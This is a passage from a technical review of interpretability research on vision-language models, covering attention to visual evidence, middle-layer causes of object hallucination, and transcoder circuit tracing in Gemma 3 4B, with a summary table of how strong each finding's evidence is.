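To test this diagnosis, the researchers increased attention to the object in every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, but the model still answered wrongly in about three quarters of the cases where the evidence was supposedly usable. Like the encoder readout in Fu and colleagues' study, the probe has the object's location, so some of the information it finds may be in a form the backbone can't easily use.

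*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure at a later stage. Deeper layers often attended to the right part of the image even when the answer was wrong. Masking the image to highlight these regions raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without further training. A model can evidently find the right evidence and still answer incorrectly if later steps give that evidence too little weight.

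### Why models mention absent objects

A model that describes an image freely can name things that aren't in it, which researchers call object hallucination. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 2,000 photographs and compares 4,397 words for objects in the photographs with 1,842 for absent ones.

When the model produced a word for a real object, it attended to the image mainly in layers 5 to 26, which Jiang and colleagues divide into two stages. In layers 5 to 18, the position that will produce the word gathers visual information, though the logit lens decodes few fitting words from the visual tokens. In layers 19 to 26, the logit lens does decode fitting words from them, and attention contributes more to the prediction.

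In the first stage, the model attended less to the image when it was producing words for absent objects. This measure alone separated real from absent objects with an AUC of 0.74. The attention heads also tended to focus on different objects before the model named an absent one, for example on several unrelated things before the word "people". Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model then combines features from several objects into one that isn't in the image.

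Attention in the middle layers affects hallucination. When the researchers combined attention across heads in these layers, hallucinations fell in three models. In the best case, the share of descriptions with an absent object fell by 24.1 points, and the share of mentioned objects that were absent fell by 6.3 points. Without this experiment, weak attention could be explained as a symptom rather than a cause, because models rely more on their own earlier text as a description gets longer, so late words could have both weaker attention to the image and more errors. The experiment can't separate the effect of weak attention from that of scattered attention.

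### Circuit tracing in Gemma 3 4B

Attention experiments can show which positions exchange information, but not what that information is. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (February 2026), Yang, Xiong and colleagues tried to follow individual concepts through Gemma 3 4B, which turns an image into 256 visual tokens and processes them in a 34-layer backbone.

They trained one transcoder for each of the 34 MLP blocks. An SAE learns to reproduce an activation, but a transcoder receives the block's input x and learns to produce its output:

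$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\left(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})\right),\qquad \mathrm{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

At most 48 features are active at each position in each layer. Researchers replace the MLP blocks with the transcoders to get a replacement model whose steps they can try to interpret. The transcoders imitate the MLP blocks imperfectly, so researchers also record each block's error, $e(x)=\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)$, and include it in the analysis as an error node.

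Next, they run one prompt and freeze the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the pattern of active features at their values for that prompt. With these fixed, everything that remains is multiplication and addition. The contribution of a source feature s to a later feature t is then

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ measures how strongly it affects the target along all the frozen paths. The contributions add up exactly to the target's input. In an invented example, a "hand" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.4 contributes 1.2 to a feature for the number five. Another feature contributes −0.1 and an error node 0.3, for a total of 1.4. About a fifth of that total has no explanation.

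The result is an attribution graph, with features as nodes and contributions as links. Software removes the weakest parts. People then examine the images and texts that activate each remaining feature, group features that seem to do the same thing, and draw a simplified circuit. Image features are harder to interpret than text features because a visual token has no word attached. Yang and colleagues used maps of the encoder's attention as a guide, but these sometimes did not highlight a relevant region.

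To test a circuit, researchers change a feature's activation from z to a chosen value v by adding $(v-z)\,d$ to the residual stream, where d is the feature's output direction. In one experiment, they gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". They then suppressed the middle-layer visual features for Mars and activated the ones found with a picture of Earth. This changed the later features and the model's answer to Earth.

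Yang and colleagues report that features representing both what a thing looks like and what it means appear only from about layer 20. In earlier layers, most features represent either images or text. When the model is given a picture of Mars, a general visual feature for planets leads to more specific ones and finally to a joint feature for the planet and its name. Visual features for planets also activate features for space shuttles, even though the picture doesn't show any.

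The boundary at layer 20 is uncertain. When the same researchers studied an addition problem shown as an image, they found numeral features in lower layers that may already combine visual and semantic content. They also had trouble interpreting the early layers, so they may have missed some joint features there. Still, *Line of Sight* found a similar rise in shared features from earlier to later layers in another model. This rise is compatible with the early transfer that Zhang and colleagues found, because information from the image can reach a word's position well before a single feature represents both the image and the word.

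### The six-fingered hand

In one case, Yang and colleagues give Gemma a picture of a hand with six fingers and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is". Gemma answers five, and its score for "6" is no higher than its scores for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1.

In the attribution graph, visual features for a hand activate features for the number five, which lead directly to the answer. The model seems to recognise a hand and supply the usual number without counting. Features for the number two are also active, perhaps because hands come in pairs.

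Yang and colleagues explain the model's failure to arrive at six in two slightly different ways. Their main account is that strong "hand" and "five" features overshadow the model's ability to count. In their detailed account of the case, they add that they found no feature for six, or for six objects, anywhere in the graph. Because they had found features for groups of three in other pictures, they lean towards thinking that the encoder never supplied the count.

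These accounts call for different remedies, and we can't tell from the graph which is right. The encoder may have failed to represent the sixth finger, or the transcoders may lack a feature for six. The information may also be in the error nodes or in a part of the graph that was pruned. A probe that counts fingers from the encoder's output would help, much as the probes in *Encoded but Unused* do for colour.

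### Tracing captions and hallucinations

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, May 2026) applied transcoders to the same model to estimate how much each image patch contributed to a word in a caption. In the paper's examples, zeroing the patches with the highest estimates lowered the word's probability more than zeroing the patches chosen with SAEs.

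A control experiment paired unrelated pictures with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" Zeroing the top patches had almost no effect, but this is a weak test of the method because no patch matters when the question doesn't need the image. More informatively, the traced graphs contained hardly any connections between the picture and the answer.

They also tested whether the shape of the graph can reveal a hallucination, using 150 answers, 100 of which GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinated. Traces for hallucinated answers covered slightly shorter distances between positions (64.5 on average, against 69.6 for the other answers) and relied slightly more on a single feature. A classifier using five such measures reached an AUC of 0.68. The random baseline scored 0.55 instead of the expected 0.5, a sign of how noisy such a small sample is. The model's confidence may be just as useful. In Basu and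 colleagues' study, confidence predicted correct answers with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.63 for attention in the middle layers.

Damianos and colleagues found that only four of 40,960 features activated for just one word, while about half activated for between 21 and 100 words. Requiring a feature to activate for only one word is too strict, since a good "dog" feature should activate for "puppy" too. But 45 features activated for all 2,413 words, and a circuit built from such features explains little.

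### How much the traces explain

The transcoders of Damianos and colleagues left about 5% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, averaged over layers. They approximate each block well, but errors in one layer change the input to the next, and the small unexplained share can still contain the detail that decides an answer. With a separate transcoder for each layer, Yang and colleagues often saw many near-duplicate image features in a graph, and they suspect that transcoders spanning several layers would work better.

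Frozen attention is a more serious limit for visual questions. The graph shows what a head passed on from the place it attended to, but not why it attended there. If many errors arise because the backbone fails to attend to the right object, as *Encoded but Unused* suggests, the graph leaves out the cause of those errors.

The circuits also depend on human judgement, and another person might group the features differently. Yang and colleagues needed 20 hours on one H100 processor to compute the activations for interpreting a single graph of about 1,000 features, which helps explain why their evidence consists of a few cases in one small model.

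Many findings about information flow rest on stronger tests, because researchers intervened on the original models:

| Conclusion | Test on the original model | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The image reaches short answers mainly through the question | Blocked attention | Four LLaVA models, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B |
| Early MLP blocks can control factual answers | Restored activations and edited weights | LLaVA |
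| Image and text tasks differ mainly in how the model reads the input | Swapped parts of circuits | Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B, Gemma 3 12B |
| Some errors occur although the evidence is present | Raised attention to the object | LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Attention in the middle layers affects hallucination | Combined attention across heads | LLaVA-1.5, Shikra, MiniGPT-4 |
| Particular visual features lead Gemma to name a planet | None, only on the replacement model | – |
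| Joint visual and semantic features start at about layer 20 | None, only by inspecting features | – |

All of these models are small by 2026 standards, with at most 13 billion weights in the backbone, and most of the tests used questions with one-word answers.

Researchers could test the planet circuit on the original Gemma without new tools. Steering only adds a vector to the residual stream, so they can add the same vector while the model's own MLP blocks are running. If a picture of Mars still led to the answer "Earth", the result would support the features without depending on how well the transcoders imitate the model.
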